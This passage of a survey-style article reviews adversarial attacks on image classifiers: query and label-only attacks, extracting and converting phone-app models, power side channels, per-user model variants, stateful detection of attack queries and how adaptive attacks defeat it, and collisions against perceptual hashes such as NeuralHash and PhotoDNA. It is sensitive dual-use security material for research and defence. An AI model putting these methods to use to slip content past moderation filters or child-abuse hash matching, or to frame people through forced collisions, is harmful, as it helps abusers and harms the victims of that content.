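| ADBA-md | Labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 273 (median), 686 (mean) | Wang and colleagues |
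| Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 63 (mean) | Eykholt and colleagues |
| PGD | Weights | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7 (mean) | Eykholt and colleagues |

Query counts from different papers can easily differ by a factor of two. RayS needed more queries in Wang and colleagues' test than in Debenedetti and colleagues', even though the looser limit of 0.05 (about 13 levels) in Wang's test should make the attack easier. The most likely reason is that the two tests attacked different versions of ResNet-50, since Wang and colleagues used the latest published weights.

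Across six ImageNet models, Wang and colleagues' attacks succeeded about 90% of the time within 1,000 queries. RayS reached about 80%, and OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump stayed below 30%. With 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on every model. Suya and colleagues give only 20% for the best label-only attack with the same number of queries, so their figure doesn't apply to every attack goal and perturbation limit. At 20 milliseconds per query, ADBA-md's average attack on ResNet-50 would take 14 seconds on a sealed phone, so hiding the weights of a classifier like this protects it very little.

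The comparison by Eykholt and colleagues is harder to interpret. They ran PGD and Square Attack 100 times each until the model made a mistake, and both succeeded every time. On a version of the model trained to resist such attacks, PGD needed 21 queries and Square Attack 72, and both again succeeded every time. But in the same paper, PGD lowers the resistant model's accuracy only from 82.60% to 51.59%, and Square Attack only to 81.32%. Eykholt and colleagues don't explain why the attacks always succeeded in one test and often failed in the other. If each round of the repeated attack started from the previous round's output, the total change could have exceeded the 8/255 limit, so the accuracy figures are a safer guide to what each attack can do within that limit.

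Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) report the lowest credible query count since 2025 in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, where they gave a label-only attack a better starting point. Without querying the target, they used CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to compute one change that pushes many different images toward a chosen class, such as "hen," and away from the other class names. They then refined the result with Sign Flip, an existing label-only attack. Against ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the average fell from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. The other half must have averaged nearly 4,700, so the starting point almost completes the attack on some images but still leaves many queries for others.

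This method requires the attacker to know the names of the target's classes, and CLIP must be able to match those names to images. CLIP does poorly with the names of individual celebrities, for example, but the attacker can use a few photos of each person instead.

Sarkar and colleagues report that their score-based attack takes 178 queries on average, with a 100% success rate, but they seem to have counted only the attack's steps. Before each step, the attack measures how sensitive the model is to a change in every 2-by-2 patch of pixels, and a 224-by-224 photo has 12,544 such patches. Probing each patch separately would take about four minutes per step at 20 milliseconds per query.

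Liu and colleagues also improve the starting point, using only the photo's own mix of coarse and fine detail, and then reverse connected regions instead of equal blocks. They report that their attack succeeds more often than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when few queries are allowed.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Most of the attacks so far succeed if the classifier makes any mistake. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as being identified as a phone's owner to unlock it. An attacker with the weights can do this with a small change to PGD, replacing the correct label with the target label and subtracting the step instead of adding it. Each step still takes one backward pass.

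An attacker needs many more queries to cause a chosen mistake than to cause any mistake. In Sarkar and colleagues' tables, Square Attack averages 401 queries for any mistake and 1,112 for a chosen one, while NES rises from 1,632 to 4,944. The two goals were tested on different models, and the first table mixes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results. Xu and colleagues say a targeted attack usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the attacker sees only labels. Those would take 3 to 17 minutes on a sealed phone, but a server's operator would have much more time to notice them.

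Much of the difficulty for label-only attackers is finding the target class at all. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 images from each of three datasets and picked a random target class for each image. They chose a second image as a reference and moved every color value up or down, depending on whether the reference was brighter or darker at that point. They tried 200 distances in each direction and checked whether any produced the target label, however large the change.

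| Data | Reference from another class | Reference from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 21.48% | 38.66% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.60% | 11.86% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.52% | 10.12% |

On ImageNet, an attacker would have to try about 192 directions on average with references from other classes, but only about ten with references from the target class. Yuan and colleagues' attack creates varied candidates from one or more photos of the target class, tests each with a single query, and then shrinks the change as RayS does. It beat five earlier label-only attacks at every budget they tested from 500 to 5,000 queries. An attacker can therefore save many queries by using a few ordinary photos of the target class, but still has to shrink the change to within the limit.

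### Models trained to resist attack

Query attacks do much worse against models hardened by adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared query attacks with AutoAttack on such models, using 5,000 ImageNet photos and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of mostly gradient-based attacks that also includes Square Attack.

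| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack (weights) | Square Attack (scores) | Sign Flip (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

Square Attack succeeds only 33–41% as often as AutoAttack, and Sign Flip less than a tenth as often. Attacks that combine surrogate models with queries also fail. One of these, TREMBA, succeeded 89.56% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 3.56% of the time against the adversarially trained one.

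A likely reason is that a resistant model leaves the attacker little room for error. If getting every sign right has ten times the effect needed to fool an ordinary model, an attacker with 60% of the signs right still has twice the effect needed. Against a resistant model, where getting every sign right is only just enough, the same attacker has a fifth of the effect needed.

Djilani and colleagues report that doubling the query budget doesn't change the pattern. Quadrupling it for TREMBA and BASES, another attack that combines surrogates with queries, didn't close the gap either. The owner of a sealed phone can make far more queries than that. If the phone returns precise scores, the owner can run PGD with the full two-sided measurement, and 100 steps would take about 30 million queries, or a week. Hiding the weights adds about a week per photo but doesn't reduce what this attacker can eventually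 achieve. Rounding the scores would hide the effect of small nudges and slow the attack further. If the phone returns only labels, finding the boundary's direction precisely would take 20 queries per color value, which is about 3 million queries, or 17 hours, for a single step.

The right surrogate can also replace some queries. When Djilani and colleagues added adversarially trained models to the surrogates that BASES uses, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's. The same change lowered its success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing, or guessing, whether the developer used adversarial training.

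A model that resists gradient attacks doesn't always resist black-box attacks equally well. One defense combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded against it only 25.48% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, but several attacks that use surrogates did better against it than against models that AutoAttack fools more often. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because the ordinary model resembles the attackers' surrogates.

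### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Some defenses make a model's gradient useless without making the model harder to fool, which is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Eykholt and colleagues describe defenses that make the gradient erratic, random, vanishingly small or enormous, and cite earlier work showing that most proposed defenses had relied on gradient masking without their designers realizing it.

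Suppose the spam filter's developer multiplies s by 100 before turning it into a probability. The filter still blocks exactly the same messages, but the example message now has s = 300, and the computer rounds its spam probability to exactly 1. The gradient is −(1 − p) times each weight, so it is now zero and PGD never moves. An attacker who estimates the gradient from small nudges also gets zero. But a label-only attacker can still find the boundary by halving, because its position hasn't changed. With no exclamation marks, it is still at 0.67 links.

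For this reason, an attack that uses only queries can beat one that uses the weights. Djilani and colleagues note that Square Attack avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on gradients, and that it outperformed gradient attacks on several benchmarks. Debenedetti and colleagues mention that when gradients are hard to compute, researchers also use label-only attacks to test models whose weights they have.

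Even when a particular white-box attack does worse than a query attack on the same model, an attacker with the weights can still do at least as well as one with only queries. Someone who has the spam filter's file can see the factor of 100, remove it and use the gradient of s. If the masking is harder to undo, they can run Square Attack or HopSkipJump on their own copy with no query limit.

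## Attacking phone apps through stand-in models and recovered weights

An attacker who extracts a model from a phone app has its architecture and weights, but usually can't run a gradient attack such as PGD on it straight away, because mobile formats leave out the backward pass. TensorFlow Lite (TFLite, now called LiteRT), the most common format, has no function that returns a gradient. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) notes that the official tool for turning a TFLite file back into a trainable model has been obsolete since TensorFlow 1.9.

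Developers also shrink many models through quantization, which stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255. To use a weight, the phone subtracts a fixed number (the zero point) and multiplies by a scale. With a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.02, a stored 178 means a weight of 1. Some models also round the values that pass between layers. A very small change to a value usually disappears in rounding, so the gradient of the rounded value is zero almost everywhere.

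The attacker also needs the app's code for preparing inputs. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) shows an object detector that works when the photo is resized to 300 by 300 pixels but gives wrong results at 256 by 256.

These obstacles matter only to an attacker who wants exact gradients, since query attacks work without them.

### Borrowing a public model

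Early attackers of app models didn't have the models' gradients, so they computed gradients on a similar public model instead. Many developers build their models by transfer learning. They take a model someone else trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer, and train the new layer on their own photos, sometimes along with a few of the layers below it. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched TensorFlow Hub, a library of public models, for ones that closely resembled the models in ten Android apps. Attacks based on these public models fooled all ten apps.

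Huang and Chen use the extracted file to build a better stand-in:

1. Compare the app's model with each public model, layer by layer. The similarity is (L − D) / L, where L is the number of layers in the two models together and D is the number of layers to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. A similarity of at least 80% counts as a match.
2. Compare the weights. The longest run of identical layers shows which ones the developer left unchanged. In one example, it covered 154 of 156 layers.
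3. Collect photos of the class to attack and of one other class, and keep those that the app's model classifies correctly. Retrain the public model to tell these two classes apart, leaving the same layers unchanged as the developer did.
4. Run a gradient attack on this two-class model and try the changed photos on the app.

The threshold in step 1 is loose, since two 100-layer models reach 80% even if 40 layers differ. The method works better if the other class in step 3 is the one the app's model most often confuses with the target.

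Huang and Chen first tested the attack on models they had built from MobileNetV2, a public model designed for phones. The table shows how many of 50 photos fooled each model.

| Task | Public model alone | Two-class stand-in | Stand-in using the most confusable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The better stand-in at least doubled the success rate, but on two of the three tasks the attack still failed on more than half of the photos. On flower models built from two other public models, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, even the best version succeeded only 20–22% of the time, although the attacker already had the target's exact weights.

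The attack is best known for fooling 38 of 53 real apps (71.7%). This figure counts apps rather than photos, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table. Huang and Chen started with 63,112 Google Play apps, of which 394 contained TFLite models. They set aside 280 that used only Google's standard detectors for faces, barcodes and text, and found that 53 of the remaining 114 used transfer learning. They attribute some of the failures to missing lists of class names and a lack of photos for rare tasks, such as recognizing prostate cancer. The 71.7% therefore partly measures how often an attacker can find the necessary materials.

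A stand-in can also come from another version of the same app. Hu and colleagues attacked the Core ML models in iPhone apps by using the companion Android apps as stand-ins, according to a 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues. An iPhone model that is hard to attack directly may therefore be no safer than its Android counterpart.

Attackers who can't read the model file can train a stand-in on the app's answers. Cao and colleagues did this by modifying Android apps to accept their inputs and record the outputs. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the resulting attacks succeeded 66.60% of the time on average across ten real apps. The apps and conditions differ from Huang and Chen's, but this success rate is no evidence that a stand-in built from the weights is better than one trained on answers.

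Tsiatsikas and colleagues also list GenDroid, a query attack that succeeded 99.12% of the time with an average of 77 queries, where earlier methods needed more than 1,000. GenDroid attacked Drebin, a system that detects malicious Android apps, rather than a model inside an app. The result is relevant to getting malware past a detector, but it doesn't show that 77 queries are enough to fool a phone's image classifier.

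### Putting the gradients back

A more direct approach is to convert the extracted model into a format that can compute gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, collected 244 TFLite models from 173,905 Google Play apps and tried to convert them to PyTorch, a standard research framework. Existing tools, which first translate a model into an exchange format called ONNX, succeeded with only 16 (6.6%). Zhou and colleagues then wrote a tool called REOM, which repairs the ONNX version before the final conversion. It makes three main kinds of repair:

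- **Quantized weights.** The ONNX version includes an extra operation that turns the stored whole numbers into weights each time the model runs, and the PyTorch converter can't handle it. REOM does the calculation once, stores the results as ordinary weights and deletes the operation.
- **Operations that don't support gradients.** REOM replaces these with basic ones that do. For example, an operation that rounds values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 becomes a division, an addition and a limit that keeps the result in that range. The replacement leaves out the rounding, so the gradient is no longer zero everywhere.
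- **Custom or outdated operations.** REOM looks for a standard operation with a similar name and runs both on 100 random inputs. It accepts the replacement if the outputs differ by no more than 0.1.

REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). The repairs for quantized weights and unsupported operations worked on every model that needed them, but the search for substitutes worked on only six of 24. All 18 failures came from custom or outdated operations. A developer who writes unusual operations can therefore still block this tool, at least until an attacker works out by hand what those operations do.

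Wu and colleagues built a similar tool, ASTM, which also recovers the code around the model. It finds where an app calls the model, traces all the code that affects the input or uses the output, and translates this code into Python. They tested 100 different models from commercial apps and found 56% vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give 47% for TIM, which appears to be a later version of the same tool. Both figures are percentages of models or apps that were vulnerable, not of adversarial images that succeeded.

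Wu and colleagues also used the recovered gradients to design physical attacks on three apps. In a physical attack, the attacker changes what the camera sees, for instance by placing a mark on the road in front of a lane detector. The attacker doesn't have to edit a photo on the victim's phone, but the change has to work from different angles and in different lighting.

### A poor stand-in against the real model

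Zhou and colleagues' main result is that REOM raises the success rate of attacks from 10.23% to 89.03%, with changes 100 times smaller. They got the lower figure by taking a similar model from TensorFlow Hub, fine-tuning it on photos they had collected, running PGD on it and transferring the results to the app's model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe that figure as the result of regular black-box techniques, but it doesn't come from a query attack. Both figures come from gradient attacks, the lower from one on a stand-in and the higher from one on a converted copy of the target.

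Both percentages are also for just one classifier, trained on ImageNet, out of the nine they tested. The table gives PGD's success rates for all nine, with the size of the change measured by ℓ2 distance.

| Classifier | Converted model, change of 0.01 | Converted model, change of 1.0 | Stand-in, change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2.90% | 99.55% | 4.02% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 100.00% | 3.02% |
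| ImageNet | 89.03% | 99.65% | 10.23% |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 100.00% | 12.42% |
| Plant | 72.31% | 99.92% | 41.40% |
| Cassava disease | 57.97% | 99.87% | 30.86% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% | 100.00% | 1.96% |
| Insect | 41.82% | 96.27% | 23.89% |
| Bird | 56.00% | 99.49% | 27.72% |

The smaller change, 0.01, works best on the ImageNet classifier. On four of the other models, it succeeds less than 3% of the time. The fairest comparison uses changes of equal size. At a size of 1.0, attacks on the converted model succeed 99% of the time on average, compared with 17% for attacks on the stand-in. Targeted attacks of the same size succeed 72–100% of the time with the converted model and at most 11% with the stand-in.

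The claim of changes 100 times smaller also needs care. On the usual scale, where color values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 0.01 lets the attacker change at most six of a photo's color values by one level out of 255. It's hard to believe that such a small change would fool an ImageNet classifier 89% of the time. Zhou and colleagues may have used another scale, or they may have fed the model fractional color values that an ordinary image file can't store, in which case saving the photo would erase most of the attack.

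The experiment shows that an attacker who has the file should convert it instead of looking for a similar public model. It doesn't show how much more an attacker can do with the weights than with unlimited queries. Zhou and colleagues ran two query attacks, but only to check that the converted models were about as easy to fool as the originals. They allowed an ℓ2 distance of 15 in those attacks and ran no query attack at a distance of 1.0.

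ADBA-md nearly always fools an ordinary ImageNet classifier with queries alone when larger changes to the image are allowed. Exact gradients probably help more when the permitted change is much smaller or the model is adversarially trained, because the attacker then has little room for error. They should also help when a quantized model's scores can take only 256 values.

### How exact the weights have to be

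The accuracy of REOM's copies differed from the originals' by up to 1.36 percentage points, yet at a distance of 1.0 almost every attack computed on the copies also worked on the originals. This raises the question of how much error in the weights an attacker can tolerate.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can't read the weights but can record the device's power use each time it runs the model. Each recording is called a trace. The attacker knows the architecture and the inputs, and works out the weights one at a time. For each plausible value of a weight, they predict how power use would vary from trace to trace, then keep the value whose predictions best match the recordings.

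The prediction depends on the leakage model, which describes what the power use reveals. Under the Hamming weight model, power use depends on the number of 1s in the value the chip has just stored. Under the Hamming distance model, it depends on how many bits changed from the previous value. If a stored value changes from 0111 to 1000, the Hamming weight of the new value is 1 and the Hamming distance is 4.

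Qaiss and colleagues simulated this attack, without any measurement noise, on an eight-layer network with about 550,000 weights that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Even with 150,000 traces, the attack didn't recover every weight exactly, mainly because of rounding. The network uses 16-bit numbers, and the next number this format can represent after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running total in a layer is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which was added.

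The same rounding makes many of the errors harmless, because a slightly wrong weight often produces the same total as the right one. With only 5,000 traces under the Hamming distance model, the recovered network was about as accurate as the original. PGD examples made on it, with an ℓ∞ limit of 5/255, fooled the original about as often as examples made with the exact weights. Both results took 20,000 traces under the Hamming weight model. Some recovered networks had the wrong sign on all the weights for one class, which Qaiss and colleagues corrected using a few labeled images.

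A surrogate they trained separately on CIFAR-10 did worse than these approximate copies. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. In another test, they kept the recovered early layers and retrained the rest until the network was within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy. The more layers they retrained, the less often the network's adversarial examples fooled the target. An attacker can tolerate small errors in a copy of the target's weights, but a different set of weights that does the same job is a weaker substitute. This also explains why Zhou and colleagues' stand-ins did badly while their imperfect conversions worked.

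The power attack is still far from practical. At 20 milliseconds per run, 5,000 traces would take less than two minutes to record, but 5,000 is enough only if the measurements are perfect. Adding a little noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold. Qaiss and colleagues then estimated a realistic noise level from earlier measurements and attacked EfficientNet-B0, a larger public network. With 12.24 million traces, they exactly recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

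A model's depth is another obstacle. Even without noise, 200,000 traces weren't enough to recover all of ResNet-18's 21 layers, and the computing for that attempt would have cost more than $5,000. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that models using whole-number arithmetic might be easier to attack, which could matter for quantized phone models, but they didn't test this.

### When one phone gives away the others

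Every copy of an app normally contains the same model, so someone who extracts it from their own phone has the exact weights used on everyone else's. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a developer can prevent this by giving each user a different version.

Versions of a model that differ only in structure don't help. If a developer splits a layer in two or adds neurons whose effects cancel out, the file looks different but the model gives the same answers, so an adversarial example that fools one version fools them all. Adversarial training also fails if every phone has the same adversarially trained model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it stopped none of the adversarial examples made on one phone from working on another.

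Their defense, VeilNN, therefore changes the model's behavior slightly as well as its structure. It writes each layer's weights as a combination of simpler patterns, then randomly adjusts the strength of each pattern, using different adjustments for each user. At the strongest setting they recommend, attack success depended on which version the attacker had:

| Attacker has the weights of | Attacker targets | Success rate |
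|---|---|---|
| The original model | Users' versions | 80.03% |
| One user's version | Other users' versions | 45.51% |
| One user's version | The original model | 41.61% |

Varying the model from phone to phone turns a white-box attack into a transfer attack. The attacker can still compute exact gradients and make unlimited queries, but only on their own version. Sealing every phone while leaving the models identical wouldn't have this effect, because an attacker could make an adversarial example by querying one phone and then use it on another.

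The protection weakens as the attacker makes larger changes. Over the range that Zhang and colleagues tested, the success rate against other users' versions rose from 43% to 65%. Retraining a separate model for each user protected users slightly less well, with attack success rising from 56% to 70%, and would take far more resources. VeilNN also reduces the models' accuracy by 3.29% on average at the recommended settings.

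The developer also has to keep the original model secret, since an attacker who has it succeeds 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with several users' versions could compare them statistically to reconstruct the original weights. To make this harder, they rearrange the layers differently in each version. They measured success rates for attacks on one version at a time. An attacker with several phones could look for a single change that fools the versions on all of them, which would probably work on more of the phones the attacker doesn't own.

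## What queries cost when the service is watching

A developer who keeps a model on a server can charge for each query, log it, slow down a customer who sends too many, ban the account, add noise to the scores the model returns, or replace the model during an attack. A developer who ships an open copy gives up almost all of these controls. They can still send out an updated model, but the attacker receives the update too.

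The query counts so far give every query equal weight. That works for an attacker using their own phone, but not for someone trying to get a banned picture onto a social network, who may lose their account after a few rejected uploads.

### A price for getting caught

Debenedetti and colleagues call a query "flagged" if the model puts it in the class the attacker is trying to escape, such as "nudity." They measure the cost of an attack as

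cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

- Q_total is the number of queries, including flagged ones.
- c₀ is the base cost of any query.
- Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries.
- c_flagged is the extra penalty for each of those.

Suppose a service charges $1 per thousand queries and closes an account after seven flagged uploads, and that a new account costs $7. Then c₀ is $0.001 and c_flagged is $1. The table applies these invented prices to the median query counts that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

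| Attack | Queries to the service | Flagged | Query charges | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $244 | $244.33 |
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | $3.59 | $1,789 | $1,792.59 |
| Offline search, then one live input | 1 | 0 | $0.001 | $0 | $0.001 |

HopSkipJump makes 11 times as many queries as RayS but costs only seven times as much, because the model flags half of HopSkipJump's queries and three-quarters of RayS's. Penalties for flagged queries make up more than 99% of the total cost of each attack.

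The attacker in the last row has extracted the same model from an app, does all the searching at home and sends only the finished image. If one finished image in 100 fails, the average penalty is one cent. This attacker doesn't need to read the weights, because nearly all of the saving comes from searching where the service can't see it. On a sealed phone that takes 20 milliseconds per query, RayS would finish in 7 seconds and HopSkipJump in 72.

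The server has to run the same model, though. If the developer retrains the server's version, the finished image becomes a transfer attack, which needs just as few queries but usually succeeds less often.

### Trading expensive queries for cheap ones

Label-only attacks usually find the decision boundary by binary search, which takes the fewest queries, but about half of those queries land on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues instead start on the unflagged side, move in small steps and stop at the first flag. They also use a two-stage search, which takes large steps until the first flag and then small steps within the last interval. Here are rough average query counts for locating the boundary among 1,000 positions.

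| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost at $1 per flag | Cost at 1 cent per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 | $5.01 | $0.06 |
| Small steps | 500 | 1 | $1.50 | $0.51 |
| Large steps, then small | 32 | 2 | $2.03 | $0.05 |

With small steps, the modified RayS made 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries than the original on three tasks. On ImageNet, that would cut the hypothetical bill from $244 to about $103.

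The stealthier versions of the attacks make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but they aren't always cheaper. OPT, one of the oldest attacks, has the largest reduction. Under an ℓ2 limit of 10, its cost would drop from $4,985 to about $2,360, which is still more than the $955 for ordinary HopSkipJump, because stealthier OPT makes 1.7 million unflagged queries. The stealthier HopSkipJump makes the fewest flagged queries of all but would cost $1,745. It is cheaper than the ordinary version only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a query.

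*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) presents attacks that can be adjusted to any ratio between the prices of flagged and unflagged queries. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the search first tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end to the flagged end. With c = 1 this is ordinary halving, and with a very large c the search moves in small steps from the unflagged end. With c = 10 it would find the boundary in the table for about 4 cents, less than any of the three searches there. The paper also modifies how HopSkipJump estimates directions, by moving its test images slightly to the unflagged side and giving more weight to the few that still get flagged. The combined method lowered costs by up to 40% in some settings.

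What the real ratio is depends on the platform. Debenedetti and colleagues looked at the rules that Facebook and X published in 2023. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photos in an album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these they estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Salmani and colleagues object that the ordinary ones still add up. A million unflagged posts would use the daily allowance of about 400 X accounts, while 100 flagged posts would use up about ten accounts. (A patient attacker could reuse the 400 accounts the next day, so this is more a limit on speed than on money.)

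Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial nudity detector, using 200 images. RayS needed 172 flagged queries, and the stealthier version needed 79. If the service banned accounts after seven violations, the attacks would require 25 and 12 accounts, respectively. The detector itself banned nobody, since its customers send it nude pictures as part of normal use. The changes to the images were visible, at 32/255, partly because a real service accepts only whole-number color values, so rounding erases small improvements.

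### Recognizing an attack by its near-identical queries

To attack one photo, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different copies of it, which ordinary customers rarely do. A service can look for this pattern with stateful detection. The service keeps a compact record of past queries, compares each new query with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close.

The original 2020 defense compared queries only within one account, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading them over several. Blacklight, from 2022, compares queries across all accounts. It rounds color values to steps of 50, converts segments of the image into short codes called hashes, and keeps 50 hashes per image. Rounding removes most small changes, so successive attack images share many hashes.

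Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested Blacklight and other defenses in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). Blacklight held every ordinary attack to a 0% success rate. But an attacker can use each rejection to learn more about how similar queries can be before the defense rejects them. Feng and colleagues built attacks that adjust to this information, and success rates rose from near 0% to almost 100%. For each combination of defense and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. On the hardest task, where the attacker saw only labels and had to get a chosen wrong answer on ImageNet photos, two of their attacks succeeded only 50% of the time against Blacklight.

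The defenses also added little to the attacker's costs. Feng and colleagues estimate the increase at under a dollar for an easy case and about $18 for a hard one, assuming queries cost $1 to $1.50 per thousand. Blacklight only rejects queries, so these figures don't include a penalty for getting caught. Banning accounts didn't help much either. Against the 2020 defense, ordinary attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average.

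A service could treat more queries as suspicious, but it would then reject more harmless ones. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, its false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At those rates, a service that handles ten million images a day would wrongly reject 90,000 of them instead of 20,000.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived an upper limit on the share of attack queries a service can catch at a given false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate appears in their general formula only as 1/(1 − rate), which is 1.002 at 0.2% and 1.009 at 0.9%, so the limit hardly changes over the range a service would accept. Their measurements are better evidence of a trade-off. On two image collections, catching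 more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker spread the queries further apart.

Newer defenses look at the whole sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one. An attack's queries gradually form a large connected tree, while ordinary queries stay scattered. This defense cut the average success rate of the 2023 attacks to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA, a similar defense. It needs about 20 queries to recognize an attack. On CIFAR-10, two attacks still succeeded 18% and 20% of the time because they can fool the model on some images within ten queries.

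Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, add a check on the scores. An attacker chooses each query according to the model's last answer, which leaves a pattern in the scores over time. Frames from a security camera also look alike, but they aren't chosen this way. The system detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, and it withstood the 2023 attacks.

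However, those attacks were designed to beat other defenses. Blacklight looked perfect until someone built an attack to beat it, so a good result against the 2023 attacks is only moderately reassuring. Lee and colleagues themselves found another way past Blacklight that needs far fewer probes.

### Noise in the scores

A service that returns scores can distort them without changing the label. A defense called AAA distorts the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. An attack succeeds once the true margin falls below zero. In AAA's simplest version, with intervals of width 1, true margins of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 appear as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. An attacker who keeps only the changes that lower the displayed margin will therefore reject the ones that lower the true margin.

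An attacker who suspects this can keep the changes that *raise* the margin instead. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent that. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) presents an attack that defeats this version by reversing direction whenever it gets stuck. The protected model's accuracy under attack dropped from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Fu and colleagues' own defense makes the displayed margin jump up and down. With intervals of width 1 and their other example settings, true margins of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 appear as about 0.05, 0.83 and 0.11, so a rise or fall in the displayed margin doesn't reliably show which way the true margin moved. They tested the defense against adaptive attacks, and it kept accuracy higher than earlier defenses even in the worst case they tried. But they designed those attacks themselves, and outsiders may find better ones.

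None of this affects label-only attacks such as RayS, because the labels stay correct. Distorting the labels too would harm ordinary customers. Feng and colleagues note that a customer who sent the same photo twice could get a wrong answer.

### The case of image matching

Platforms use perceptual hashes to look for known child sexual abuse images. These are short codes that stay the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The platform compares each picture's hash with a list of hashes of known illegal images. An attacker may want to change an illegal image's hash to escape detection, or give a harmless image a hash from the list (a forced collision) to frame somebody or flood the reviewers.

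Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would do this matching themselves, using a neural network called NeuralHash that produces a 96-bit hash. The network was already inside Apple's operating systems. The blog Educated Guesswork reported that a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had reverse-engineered the network and that Cory Cornelius had used the result to build two images with the same hash. The blog called this unsurprising and said it didn't really change the situation. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, wrote that the leak of the weights led to many artificial collisions.

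By November 2021, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, had measured how easy this was. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and tried to alter each of 10,000 photos so that its hash matched the closest one in a stand-in list made from 20,580 dog pictures. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photos, in 1,190 gradient steps on average. At a tenth of a second per step, that takes about two minutes per photo, with no queries to Apple. Matching the closest hash is easier than matching the hash of one particular image. A single collision wouldn't have led to a report, because Apple's design required a minimum number of matches and then a review. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism, but left NeuralHash on its devices.

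Microsoft introduced PhotoDNA in 2009 and kept the algorithm secret, and platforms mostly run it on their servers. Facebook's PDQ has been open source since 2019, so nobody has to extract it. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attacked both with a method based on HopSkipJump. They tried to give one image the hash of an unrelated one, and met their benchmark on all 30 pairs for PDQ and on 17 of 30 for PhotoDNA.

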